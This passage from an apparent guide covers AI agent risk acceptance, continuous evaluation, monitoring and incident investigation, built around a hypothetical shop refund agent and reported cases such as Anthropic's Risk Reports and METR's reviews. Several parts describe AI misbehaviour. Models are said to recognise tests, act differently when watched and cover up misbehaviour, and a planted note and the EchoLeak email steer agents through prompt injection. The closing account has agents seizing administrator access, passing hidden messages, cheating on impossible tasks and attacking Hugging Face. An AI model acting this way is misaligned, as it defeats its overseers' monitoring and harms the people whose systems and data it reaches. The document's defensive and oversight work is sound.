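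The plan of action makes unrepaired weaknesses a routine part of an approval. For any large system, a package that listed none would be suspicious. Under the framework, the official judges which weaknesses can wait, whereas Srivastava's rules forbid some approvals altogether. He lists five possible outcomes, which he calls dispositions.

| Decision | Srivastava's term | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
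| Approve | Deploy | It handles all refund requests within its limits until the authorization expires |
| Approve with limits | Restrict | It runs the 30-day pilot |
| Repair first | Remediate | It gains no new work until the builders fix the fault and independent testers check the repair |
| Refuse | No exact equivalent | It never starts |
| Withdraw | Stop | The shop suspends it until someone resolves the problem, or retires it |
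| Pass to a higher authority | Escalate | The product manager sends the decision to the executive, and nothing expands in the meantime |

Srivastava's list has no separate term for refusing a new system outright. *Remediate* implies that a repair is possible, and *Stop* mainly means withdrawing a system already in use. An organisation that adopts the list should add a term for refusal, or a bad proposal may come back every month with another small repair.

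His rules forbid a full *Deploy* while any claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved, or while an absolute prohibition, such as "no unauthorized refund ever goes through", lacks supporting evidence. Some of that evidence can come only from real use, so a new agent could never qualify if the only choices were approval and refusal. A limited pilot allows that evidence to be collected, provided that the safeguards hold during the pilot.

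Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models is a large-scale example of approval with limits. In a reply that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei wrote that the company first had such models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until then it offered them only to a limited set of partners, for defensive work. Amodei was answering a critic and presented the delay as a sacrifice for safety, so his account is not impartial. Still, offering the models only to chosen partners for one purpose limited who could misuse them.

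A developer that decides not to release a model still has to decide whether to use it internally. Anthropic has no plans to ship its internal Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* includes it among the unreleased models that have sped up the company's research. Staff who use such a model give it access to code and computers, so internal use needs its own risk acceptance. The shop would face the same question if it barred the refund agent from talking to customers but let clerks use it to draft decisions.

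### Acceptable risk in law

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to judge that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add safeguards for those it can't eliminate, and give users the information and training they need. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined beforehand. The Act sets no general figure for acceptable risk, so the provider has to choose and defend its own criteria.

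These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent is probably in neither group. The shop could still adopt the requirement to judge the risk from each hazard as well as the total risk, because the total can be low even when one hazard is intolerable.

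Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with duties that have applied since August 2025. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those with what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Under this chapter, a signatory defines tiers of risk in advance, explains how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin for errors in its tests and failures of its safeguards. If the signatory finds the risk unacceptable, it must take measures such as restricting the model, withholding it or withdrawing it from the market.

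American banks have less regulatory guidance on agents. Srivastava notes that supervisory guidance on models long required validation before use, continued monitoring and documented decisions about changes. In April 2026 regulators replaced it with guidance that does not cover generative or agentic AI. A bank can apply the same practices to an agent, but it has to write its own acceptance criteria.

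### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The most detailed public records of this kind of judgment are Anthropic's Risk Reports. They cover dangers far more serious than a mistaken refund, but they show how a written risk judgment changes when outsiders review it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run for these reports, assessed the risk that the company's deployed models might act against their developers' intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review and a review by METR.

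Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has called for a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report should set out the threats, the evidence, the safeguards, a risk analysis and a review of past decisions, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are among those who can veto major advances in capability. Anthropic promises only to "work towards" regular, comprehensive external review, and it can change the policy at any time. In thezvi's view, the arrangement therefore depends on trust in the company.

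As an outside reviewer, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, with an account of the differences. A section of METR's review distinguishes the public evidence from the non-public evidence that Anthropic supplied, so readers can tell which parts they have to take on trust.

The February Risk Report also argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review in May, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The updated review took into account the revisions that METR had discussed with Anthropic and expected it to make to the public report, and still found the support inadequate. METR objected to the argument, and the conclusion could still be true.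 But an accepting authority who relied on the report would have been accepting a risk whose size nobody had properly established.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The Next Web reports that the company raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The company also recorded that, for eleven months until April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on 133 million chats with contractors.

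The August report also acknowledges a weakness in its evidence. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the report's warning that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Models may also understand the monitoring better than researchers think, which would reduce confidence that models can't exploit its gaps. A risk acceptance should state such doubts beside the figures they affect.

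However, a report can include a doubt that has no effect on its conclusions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that the August report concedes versions of several of his objections without changing its conclusions, much as reviewers complained about DeepMind's safety case. He also finds it odd that the report's core threats exclude cyberattacks. The shop can guard against ignored doubts by requiring a sentence after each one on how it changed the estimate, or why it didn't.

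The August report covers three threats: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR's *Updates* page lists a review of the misalignment section on 20 October and one of the automated-research section on 5 November. It lists no review of the weapons section, where the lapse with the filters appears. Both reviews came out more than two months after the report, too late to influence the original judgment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not done so when thezvi wrote *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In that piece, thezvi says METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk is low.

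### A threshold that was hard to read

METR's work in November also shows why a criterion needs a rule for uncertain results. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. According to the August report, the company had not reached this threshold.

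Anthropic then let METR examine internal data and interview staff for 11 weeks. METR's best estimate was that by October capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took these results to mean that Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold.

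An estimate of 1.9 is just below the limit of two, but its interval extends well above two. Srivastava's rule requires the upper bound to be under the limit too, so Anthropic's claim to be below the limit would be unresolved by October. The figures don't prove that Anthropic had crossed it, either. If the company had decided beforehand which of these figures would count, it would have known from the result what to do. The upper bound is the better choice when late action is dangerous and early action is only expensive.

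The result also depended on which models METR counted. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Two of those models finished training after the August report's cut-off, so the company's judgment could have been right in July but wrong by October. METR added that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate real improvement.

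Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his promise of a further report on where the company stands against its policy. Promising a report is a reasonable response to new evidence, but it doesn't replace a decision. If the shop learns that its refund agent may have crossed a limit, the executive should restrict the agent while she waits for the analysis.

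### The risk of a paper exercise

A company can fill in every field of a risk acceptance without learning anything. A busy executive who receives a dozen a month may sign them all, and staff will soon copy the text from the last one. There is also little evidence that such records improve decisions. Srivastava says three of his hypotheses are untested: that teams can complete his records at an acceptable cost, that the records change decisions, and that his rules block bad approvals without blocking many good ones.

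Anthropic's reports offer limited evidence both for and against the view that formal risk acceptance is a mere formality. The company raised a risk rating and disclosed a serious lapse, which it probably would not have done if the process were only a formality. But METR, which could check the company's judgments because they were written down, found in May that one conclusion lacked adequate support even after the planned revisions.

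The most practical remedy is to make the agent's access depend on the document. The shop's payment server could accept the agent's credentials only while a current acceptance exists for that configuration. The agent would then stop on 30 April unless the executive had signed again, so an expired acceptance could not go unnoticed. Staff will be tempted to rush the renewal to avoid an interruption, so the shop should begin the review well before the deadline and make sure that clerks can take over.

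The shop can also test the approval process by occasionally giving the executive a draft with a planted error, such as a model version that differs from the one in the test record, to see whether she notices before she signs. If she misses several, she may need fewer acceptances to read or more help reading them. A company that has never refused or restricted anything should also ask why, although a good internal process may stop weak proposals before they reach her.

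Small risks don't need all of this. If the executive spends an hour on a change to the agent's greeting, she has an hour less for the approval queue. A product owner can accept such changes with a few lines that give the configuration, the reason and the date.

### Legal exposure

Managers sometimes hesitate to record a fault they have not repaired, because a lawyer for an injured customer might use the document against them. The worry has some basis. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford over a fire in one of its Pinto cars. Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger, and the court found that the company could have fixed it cheaply but had weighed the cost of repair against deaths and injuries.

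If the executive accepted the risk without writing it down, a claimant could usually still prove what the shop knew from the red team's report, the engineers' messages and witnesses' accounts of the meeting. But the executive would have no record from the time showing that she took care. Where a law requires a documented risk assessment, the missing record could itself be a breach.

Negligence usually depends on whether someone took reasonable precautions. The American judge Learned Hand expressed one version of this test in 1947 as a formula. A party is negligent if

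B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a cap on the approval queue costs £2,000 and would prevent a 5% chance of a £100,000 loss. The expected loss is £5,000, so leaving out the cap would look negligent. If the precaution cost £50,000, a record of that comparison could help the shop's defence. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, and the Ford case shows how badly a jury may react when a company uses such arithmetic to tolerate injuries.

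Legal privilege can protect some communications between the shop and its lawyers, but the rules differ between countries and generally don't protect the underlying facts. Engineers and duty managers also need the acceptance to run the agent, so keeping it secret is impractical. The shop should ask a lawyer about the wording before a dispute arises, keep guesses about blame out of the document, and describe the fault and the safeguards accurately. If the lawyer warns that a finding would look indefensible in court, the executive probably has good reason to fix the fault before launch.

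## How continuous evaluation keeps an acceptance valid

The operations executive accepted the refund agent's risk based on tests of one version of the agent, using the attacks the red team knew at the time. Two weeks into the pilot, the vendor may have updated the model, customers may be asking for different things, and someone may have posted a better attack online. The acceptance would still be signed, but some of the test results behind it would no longer apply to the system the shop is running.

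*Continuous evaluation* is the testing and monitoring that follow approval. It does not require the shop to rerun every test constantly. *Regression tests* repeat earlier tests after a change. For example, the shop can replay the red team's 200 attacks overnight to learn whether an old weakness has come back. But the builders know those attacks, so passing is weak evidence that the agent can resist new ones.

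*Live monitoring* tracks real requests, for example by comparing the refunds the agent attempted each day with those the server paid. It can reveal that losses have crossed a limit, but Srivastava notes that it does not show that the safeguards work. The server may, for instance, have gone all month without an over-limit request to reject. To test the safeguards, the shop needs *periodic independent challenge*, in which outside testers return and force failures, including failures of the monitor. Srivastava suggests retesting each safeguard monthly for the most dangerous failures, but offers that interval only as an illustration.

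Tests and monitoring produce evidence for *reauthorization*. The accepting authority considers that evidence, then decides whether to accept the risk again, change the terms or refuse.

### Which changes void which evidence

An acceptance covers only the configuration and conditions that the testers examined, but most changes void only part of the evidence.

| Change | Example at the shop | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that can stand |
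|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor retires the version the team tested | How often planted notes lead to over-limit requests | Direct calls to the payment server |
| Prompt | The builders add a paragraph about vouchers | Tests of how the agent follows its instructions | Server limits |
| Tool | The agent gets a new way to pay | Forced calls to the old tool | Tests of access to customer records |
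| Permission | The agent can now read gift recipients' addresses | Disclosure tests, which never put those addresses at risk | Tests of the refund limit |
| Data | The shop imports order notes from a company it has bought | Tests of text that strangers can plant | Server limits |
| User population | The shop starts selling to businesses | Failure rates and loss estimates from household customers | Direct calls to the payment server |
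| Threat | A working attack circulates online | Estimates of how often attacks happen, and clean results against weaker attacks | Any failure the team has already shown |

A clean result should lapse when the test conditions change, but a failure should stay on the record until a retest shows that it no longer occurs. Otherwise the shop could clear its findings just by updating the model.

Engineers can log most of these changes, provided the vendor announces its updates. But customers and attackers can also change their behaviour without notice, even when the shop has changed nothing. The shop can track the mix of customers and the size of their claims, and ask the red team about new attacks. It will still miss some changes, so an acceptance needs an end date as well as a list of triggers.

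Srivastava proposes an *Evidence Validity Register* to work out which evidence a change affects. Each entry links a piece of evidence to the claim it supports, the exact configuration, the test conditions, an owner and a review date. It also lists the components the evidence depends on and the strength of each dependency. A default table then gives the effect of a change.

| Dependence on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
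|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

If evidence is marked *review*, a person must confirm that it still applies. Evidence marked *retest* can support the current authorization until a set deadline, but can't support giving the agent more authority. *Invalid* evidence can't support either, so the claim becomes unresolved. If an entry lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, so nobody gains by leaving the field blank.

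The refund agent's acceptance is stricter than the register because it lapses after any change to the model, tools or payment check. The two are compatible because the executive must decide again after a lapse, and the register specifies how much testing she needs before she does.

### A new payment tool

Suppose the pilot went well and the executive signed a new 90-day acceptance on 1 May 2027. In June the shop's payment provider replaces the refund tool. The old tool could return money only to the card the customer had used. The new one can also send money to any bank account, and the shop may never recover a transfer that goes to the wrong person.

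An engineer records this in the register as a major change. The forced over-limit calls depended critically on the old tool, so their results are no longer valid evidence, and the claim that the server blocks over-limit refunds is now unresolved. The shop learned from its goodwill credits that a new way of paying may bypass a check that worked on the old one. The planted-note tests and the stop drill need a retest. The tests of access to other customers' orders remain valid because they don't depend on the payment tool.

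However, the new tool also stores bank details, which the shop did not hold when the team ran its disclosure tests. The red team also has to update its threat model, because a register that tracks when old evidence lapses won't reveal a hazard that nobody has tested.

When the provider switches off the old tool, the shop reduces the agent's authority. The agent can still read requests and draft refunds, but clerks check and send the refunds. Engineers withhold the new tool's credentials from the agent, so the reduction does not depend on the model following an instruction. The executive approved this fallback in May, so the duty manager can apply it at once.

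The red team then runs only the tests the change requires. It makes 60 over-limit calls, and the server rejects them all. It also tries 60 times to pay a bank account the customer does not own, and all 60 payments go through because the tool checks that the account exists but not who owns it. The builders change the server so that the agent can pay only the original card. The team tries another 60 bank transfers, which all fail, then repeats the planted-note tests and stops the agent while payments are in the queue.

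The executive now has to decide again. She accepts card refunds through the new tool until the end of July and leaves bank transfers to the clerks. Under Srivastava's rules, an authorization cannot outlast the evidence it depends on, so she could not have chosen a date later than the earliest expiry date in the register.

### Ongoing authorization in the US government

A system with a fixed-term approval can run until the approval expires unless something prompts an earlier review. US agencies have an alternative called *ongoing authorization*. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine) traces it to a memorandum in which the White House budget office told NIST to publish a process and criteria for it. The second revision of NIST's Risk Management Framework added a separate task for it and relied more heavily on continuous monitoring, according to NIST (2021).

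The authorizing official still accepts the risk, but does so repeatedly. According to Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, the official signs a memorandum that sets a review frequency for the system instead of a termination date. At each review, the official decides whether the risk is still acceptable. An event can also prompt a decision between reviews.

ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook*, which government and industry staff wrote in a personal capacity, lists the conditions for continuous authorization. The system must be in operation and the authorizing official must first have approved it in the ordinary way. A monitoring programme must cover every safeguard often and thoroughly enough, with manual checks where automatic ones are impossible. The official remains accountable and must be able to see the results on demand. The authorization needs no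 end date as long as these results keep arriving.

The last condition is the most useful one for an agent. If the shop's daily refund report doesn't arrive, the executive no longer knows whether the risk is acceptable, so the payment server should stop accepting the agent's credentials until the report arrives. A fixed-term approval would let the agent run without monitoring until the approval expired.

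ATARC also suggests alert thresholds, some of which are too slow for agents. One triggers an alert only when the average time to detect a security incident exceeds 72 hours. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would handle 30,000 in that time. An approval with no end date could also become permanent if the official acknowledges each report without reading it. For a high-assurance agent, the organization should combine ongoing review with a fixed expiry, at least until it has measured how well its monitors work.

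### Authority that shrinks and recovers

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) proposes automating some of these adjustments. The responsible person would set a ceiling on what the agent may do, and software would then determine how much of that authority the current evidence supports.

His main distinction is between valid and applicable evidence, and evidence counts only if it is both. If a trading agent was tested in calm markets, the result is still genuine and current during a crash, so it remains valid, but it is not applicable because the agent is operating outside the test conditions. The agent can lose authority even if nobody has changed its model, tools or prompt. This approach handles changes in users and threats better than Srivastava's default table, which covers component changes, although his register does record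 the conditions of each test.

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In one test, the market moved from a normal state to one that the evidence did not cover. The agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it lost the authority to trade live or place orders by itself. When the market returned to normal, the software restored the agent's authority. In another test, a change to a dashboard's colour scheme did not affect the agent's authority.

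The prototype also handles approvals that go out of date in a queue. Each version of the agent's authority has a number, and every approved order carries the number of the version it was approved under. An order approved under version 1 reached the execution gateway after the authority had shrunk to version 2, and the gateway rejected it before it got to the broker. The shop has the same problem if a refund approved the day before the tool changes is still waiting the day after. Shajari's check works only at the local gateway, so it would not stop an order that had already passed the gateway when the authority changed.

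A further test applied two policies to identical evidence after the same change. The cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. Evidence therefore can't replace an accepting authority, because someone still has to choose the policy and answer for it.

The two proposals differ in who acts on a change. Srivastava's register flags that a decision is needed, and a person makes it, whereas Shajari's software removes and restores authority itself under a policy approved in advance. Reducing authority automatically is easy to defend, since a wrong reduction usually causes only a delay. Restoring it automatically is riskier, because an attacker might make conditions look normal again or the software might misread them. The shop could let the server restore the agent's authority after a brief outage, but require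 the executive's signature after a change to the system.

Neither proposal has had much testing. Srivastava's register exists only as a demonstration script that applies the default table to four invented records. He chose the script's dependencies to reproduce results he had already published, so its agreement with them is not evidence that the method works. Shajari reports 48 scenario tests, all in the trading prototype. They show that the software followed its design in those cases, but they do not cover live behavioural monitoring, delegation between agents or a real outside provider. Both methods also depend on people listing the right dependencies, and neither has been shown to find a missing one.

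### How much harm comes before the first detection

Reviewers often check only a sample of an agent's work. Suppose one task in 10,000 is harmful, the shop reviews a random 5% of tasks, and the reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful ones they see. The chance that they catch any particular harmful action is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, or one in 25. On average, then:

harmful actions up to the first detection = 1 / 0.04 = 25

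tasks up to the first detection = 25 × 10,000 = 250,000

The 25 harmful actions include the one that the reviewers catch. At 10,000 tasks a day, the first detection would take 25 days on average, but it could easily take longer. There is a 36% chance that the reviewers miss all of the first 25 harmful actions, and about a 5% chance that they miss all of the first 73.

A lack of detections is therefore weak evidence that harmful actions are rare. If the true rate were one in 10,000 tasks, the monitor would still detect nothing in 250,000 tasks 37% of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 750,000 tasks without a detection. A 30-day pilot with 50 requests a day has only 1,500 tasks, so it would probably contain no harmful actions.

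The calculation uses an 80% catch rate for every kind of harm. If the reviewers always recognise four common kinds but never a fifth, the average could still be 80%, but the fifth kind would continue indefinitely. The shop should plant examples of each kind among the tasks under review and measure the catch rates separately.

Reviewing every task would reduce the average to 1.25 harmful actions over 12,500 tasks, but it would take 20 times the effort. Reviewing only the riskiest tasks takes less. If the shop can pick out 5% of tasks that contain 60% of the harmful ones, the chance of catching each harmful action rises to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the first detection comes after about two of them. Srivastava would also reserve some effort for random audits, which is sensible because the shop may be wrong about where the risk lies.

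Late detection is still useful when the harm is reversible. Once the reviewers find one bad refund, the shop can search its records for similar ones and correct them. But if the agent has shown a customer's address to a stranger, the shop can't undo it. Srivastava writes the chance that monitoring contains a failure as d × t × c, where d is the chance of detecting it, t the chance of then intervening in time, and c the chance that the intervention contains the harm. If review happens after a disclosure, t is zero, so better detection can't help that customer, though it can protect later ones.

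Irreversible actions therefore need a check before they take effect. Srivastava sorts actions into four classes: no external effect, automatically reversible, reversible with effort or compensation, and irreversible. The acceptance can name the class at which a person must approve each action. If a person reviewed every task in advance and caught 80% of the harmful actions, five of the 25 in 250,000 tasks would still go through. Where five would be too many, the shop should remove the agent's ability to take the action, as it did with gift recipients' addresses, or block the action on the server.

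### Monitoring in practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, is the best available account of current practice. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with government, industry and academic experts. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has.

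Participants agreed that monitoring was necessary but described few settled ways of doing it. They lacked trusted standards, were often unsure what to measure, and did not always know what to do when they found an anomaly. One asked whether "continuous" really means continuous, and some asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, without which a team can't tell whether a system has got worse.

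Several of their difficulties would affect the shop. Correct answers to compare with the agent's are often late, expensive or unavailable, so the shop may not learn that a refund was improper until a customer complains. Logs may be scattered across the vendor, the payment provider and the shop. Customers tend to ignore feedback forms unless they are unhappy. How people interact with AI also came up proportionally more often in the workshops than in the research papers, and Rao and colleagues think this area may be neglected. At the shop, for example, an approver might read every request in April but be approving them without reading by July.

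The publication collects opinions and examples but does not measure how common each problem is. Its workshops took place before the agents and incidents of 2026. Some of those incidents show similar weaknesses at organisations with plenty of expertise. METR took three weeks to notice a stolen key, and Anthropic's biological-weapons filters failed to run on contractors' chats for eleven months. In both cases, a simple check that a limit or filter was working could have reduced the problem.

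### Why monitoring can't replace the red team

A company that has paid for good monitoring may wonder why it should keep paying outsiders to attack the system. Monitors run every hour and cover real customer interactions, while a red team visits occasionally and works from its own ideas about attackers. One workshop participant complained that third-party evaluations are often one-off events. For a shop, a daily count of improper refunds might well prevent more losses than a yearly red-team report.

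A monitor detects only what its designers built it to detect, and it can't show how the safeguards would respond to an attack until someone attacks the system. The monitor can also be broken, and the staff who built it may test it only with failures they know it can catch.

More of the same monitoring would also not help against a model that behaves differently when it recognises that someone is watching, a concern Rao and colleagues report from the research literature. Outside testers can try to make the agent evade the monitor, then compare its actions with independent records, such as the payment server's.

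Monitoring can still reduce the amount of red teaming the shop needs. If the shop sees in its records that customers have started uploading receipts with hidden text, the testers can start there. If nothing has changed and the monitors pass their staged tests, the shop can reasonably wait longer before the next full engagement. Rao and colleagues list the right balance between automated testing and human red teaming as an open question, so any fixed interval is a judgment.

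### Whether constant retesting is workable

Some object that nobody could deploy an agent if every change required a new approval, and government experience partly supports them. According to ATARC, an initial authorization takes 6 to 36 months and sometimes costs more than $1.5 million per system. Teams often freeze updates while they wait, so the system can be out of date by the time an official approves it.

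Strict triggers can also encourage evasion. In a comment in OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), a reviewer warned that agencies might avoid reauthorization by deciding that no change was ever "significant", or by delaying valuable upgrades. He wanted a new authorization only after a fundamental transformation of the system. That would be too lenient for an agent, since a single new tool let the refund agent send money to strangers. But the evasion he predicted is plausible, and a product manager who can choose whether to log a change as a patch or a major one could do the same, so someone outside the product team should decide.

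Proportional retesting avoids much of the work of full retests. Suppose the shop makes 20 changes in a month and a full retest takes five working days. Retesting everything after each change would take 100 working days. If 14 of the changes are patches that need about an hour's review each, five are minor changes that need half a day of regression tests each, and one is a major change that needs four days, proportional retesting would take between eight and nine days. These figures are invented, and they leave out the time needed to keep the register up to date, which has not yet been tested.

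Many small patches can add up to a different system. Srivastava's register does not handle this, and he advises organisations to set a cumulative limit. For instance, the shop could treat every tenth patch to the prompt as a major change, or group routine changes into one monthly release. It should apply urgent security fixes at once and limit the agent to drafting refunds until the tests are finished.

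The system's design affects the cost even more. If the safety case depends on a server limit that rarely changes, rather than on the model's behavior, the shop can update its model more often and spend less on testing.

Some agents will still cost too much to keep under evaluation. The refund agent saves the shop about £30,000 a month. If a day of testing costs £1,000, nine days a month would be worth paying for, but 100 days would cost more than the agent saves. In that case, the shop should give the agent less authority or switch it off.

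## How incidents are investigated and fed back

Suppose that on 12 July 2027, while the refund agent is running under the acceptance that expires at the end of the month, an approver finds her name on an above-limit refund she has never seen. The payment server let it through because the agent had attached the number of an approval she gave for a different order. Under the executive's terms, one such refund ends the authorization.

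During *containment*, the duty manager stops further harm by disabling the agent's credentials and handing the queue to clerks. *Forensic reconstruction* then establishes what happened and in what order, including what the agent read, what it sent to the server and where the money went. *Causal analysis* explains why it happened, for instance why the server accepted the same approval twice. The *assignment of responsibility* determines who must repair the fault, compensate anyone harmed and answer for the decision to run the agent.

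These tasks can interfere with one another. Wiping a compromised machine contains an attack quickly but destroys the record of what the attacker did. Disabling credentials preserves that record, so the shop should do that instead when it would stop the harm as quickly. An engineer who fears dismissal over the faulty check has a reason to say little about it, so the shop should give fact-finding and discipline to different people and finish the fact-finding first. Even a known cause may not show who was at fault, since the engineer may have exactly followed a specification that didn't cover reused approvals because nobody had thought about them.

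The shop shouldn't wait for a loss before it investigates. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's distinction between an incident, which leads to harm, and a hazard, which plausibly could. If the server had rejected the reused approval, the shop could have learned almost as much about the agent without losing any money.

### Evidence that must exist beforehand

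Investigators need six kinds of evidence about an agent, and most of it is impossible to recreate afterwards.

| Evidence | What it shows about the refund | Where the shop should keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and effects | How much money left, when, and to which card | Records of the payment server and payment provider |
| Tool calls | The amount, order and approval number the agent sent | The payment server, which logs each call as it arrives |
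| Transcripts | What the agent read, and the reasoning and messages it produced | A separate log store |
| Versions | Which model, prompt, tools and payment check were running | Dated deployment records |
| Permissions | What the agent's credentials opened that day | The access-control system |
| Environment state | The order record and approval queue before and after | Dated snapshots |

Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and the software that connects the model to its tools. Otherwise investigators may know that a bad request reached the server but not whether the model wrote it that way. The developer and deployer should also keep change logs and settings such as random seeds, because investigators need them to rerun the event. A report to outsiders can leave out personal details, as long as investigators who need the full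 logs can get them.

The shop has to decide how long to keep these logs before it knows which days matter. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days may be too short. In the earlier example, an agent does one harmful thing a day and reviewers have a one-in-25 chance of catching each. They have a 29% chance of missing the first 30, and the log of the first would then be deleted before anyone knew to look for it. Keeping logs for 90 days cuts the chance of losing that first log this way to under 3%. The shop should also check its contract with the model vendor, since some customers' agreements have the vendor store nothing.

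Keeping the logs longer increases the risk that someone steals the customer data in them. The shop can limit this risk by encrypting the logs, restricting who may read them and deleting them on schedule unless an investigation is open.

The agent must not be able to change the evidence. METR argued in October 2026 that AI systems were beginning to cover up misbehaviour, and that developers should protect the tools that record what an agent does as strictly as any other critical security system. The log store should accept new entries but no edits or deletions, and the agent's credentials should not give access to it. Investigators can then compare the transcript with the payment server's own record. If a call appears only in the server's record, something is wrong with the transcript.

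### System, context and cognition

Investigators can easily stop at the first cause they find. Ezell and colleagues try to prevent this with a framework of three kinds of cause.

- **System factors** come from how people built the agent. They include training data and feedback, training methods, the standing instructions in the system prompt, and the *scaffolding*, the code that passes information between the model and its tools.
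- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool with too much access or a web page with planted instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are breakdowns in what the agent does with its information. It may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice incorrectly.

The last category describes observable behaviour. Ezell and colleagues don't assume that an agent has a human-like mind. They apply the framework to EchoLeak, the email vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The system factor was scaffolding that neither caught the malicious input nor stopped confidential data from going to an outsider. The contextual factor was that anyone could put text into an inbox that Copilot read.

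The cognitive error is harder to establish. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly would help with the first problem but do little for the second. To tell which occurred, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, and the model's reasoning and outputs, all of which Microsoft left out of its public advisories. Even the reasoning might not show which occurred, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced its action.

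The reused approval at the shop had a cause of each kind. The server never marked approvals as used, a customer's note told the agent to quote an old approval number, and the model treated the note as an instruction. The shop should repair the server first, so that it rejects used approvals even if the model follows another such note.

The framework has no category for managers' decisions. Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which looks for causes in supervision and the organisation as well as in the cockpit. Investigations of agent incidents should do the same. In the shop's case, somebody approved the payment check without asking for a test of reused approvals, and the shop needs to know whether that person lacked time, information or a reason to ask.

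### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI dealt with a related problem days before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the problem to 26 June, when agents gained administrator access to the internal store from which they installed software packages. They were also leaving messages for one another there. On 4 July their heavy use of the store caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations, worked on the vulnerability that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July.

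The switch erased all the messages on the old board, including evidence of how the agents had come to cooperate. Agents could still use the new copy in the same way. OpenAI let experiments restart on 7 July, and within about a day agents were exchanging messages through the store again. By 13 July they had regained administrator access.

The new experiments used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which they had not planned. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another. Many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found the other agents. Roughly 1,200 joined the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging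 Face, using exposed credentials and weaknesses in its systems to reach private data and spread through its infrastructure.

Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, when many runs ended at the same moment, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed the runs but don't know why, so the drop in activity on 12 July is not evidence that a safeguard worked.

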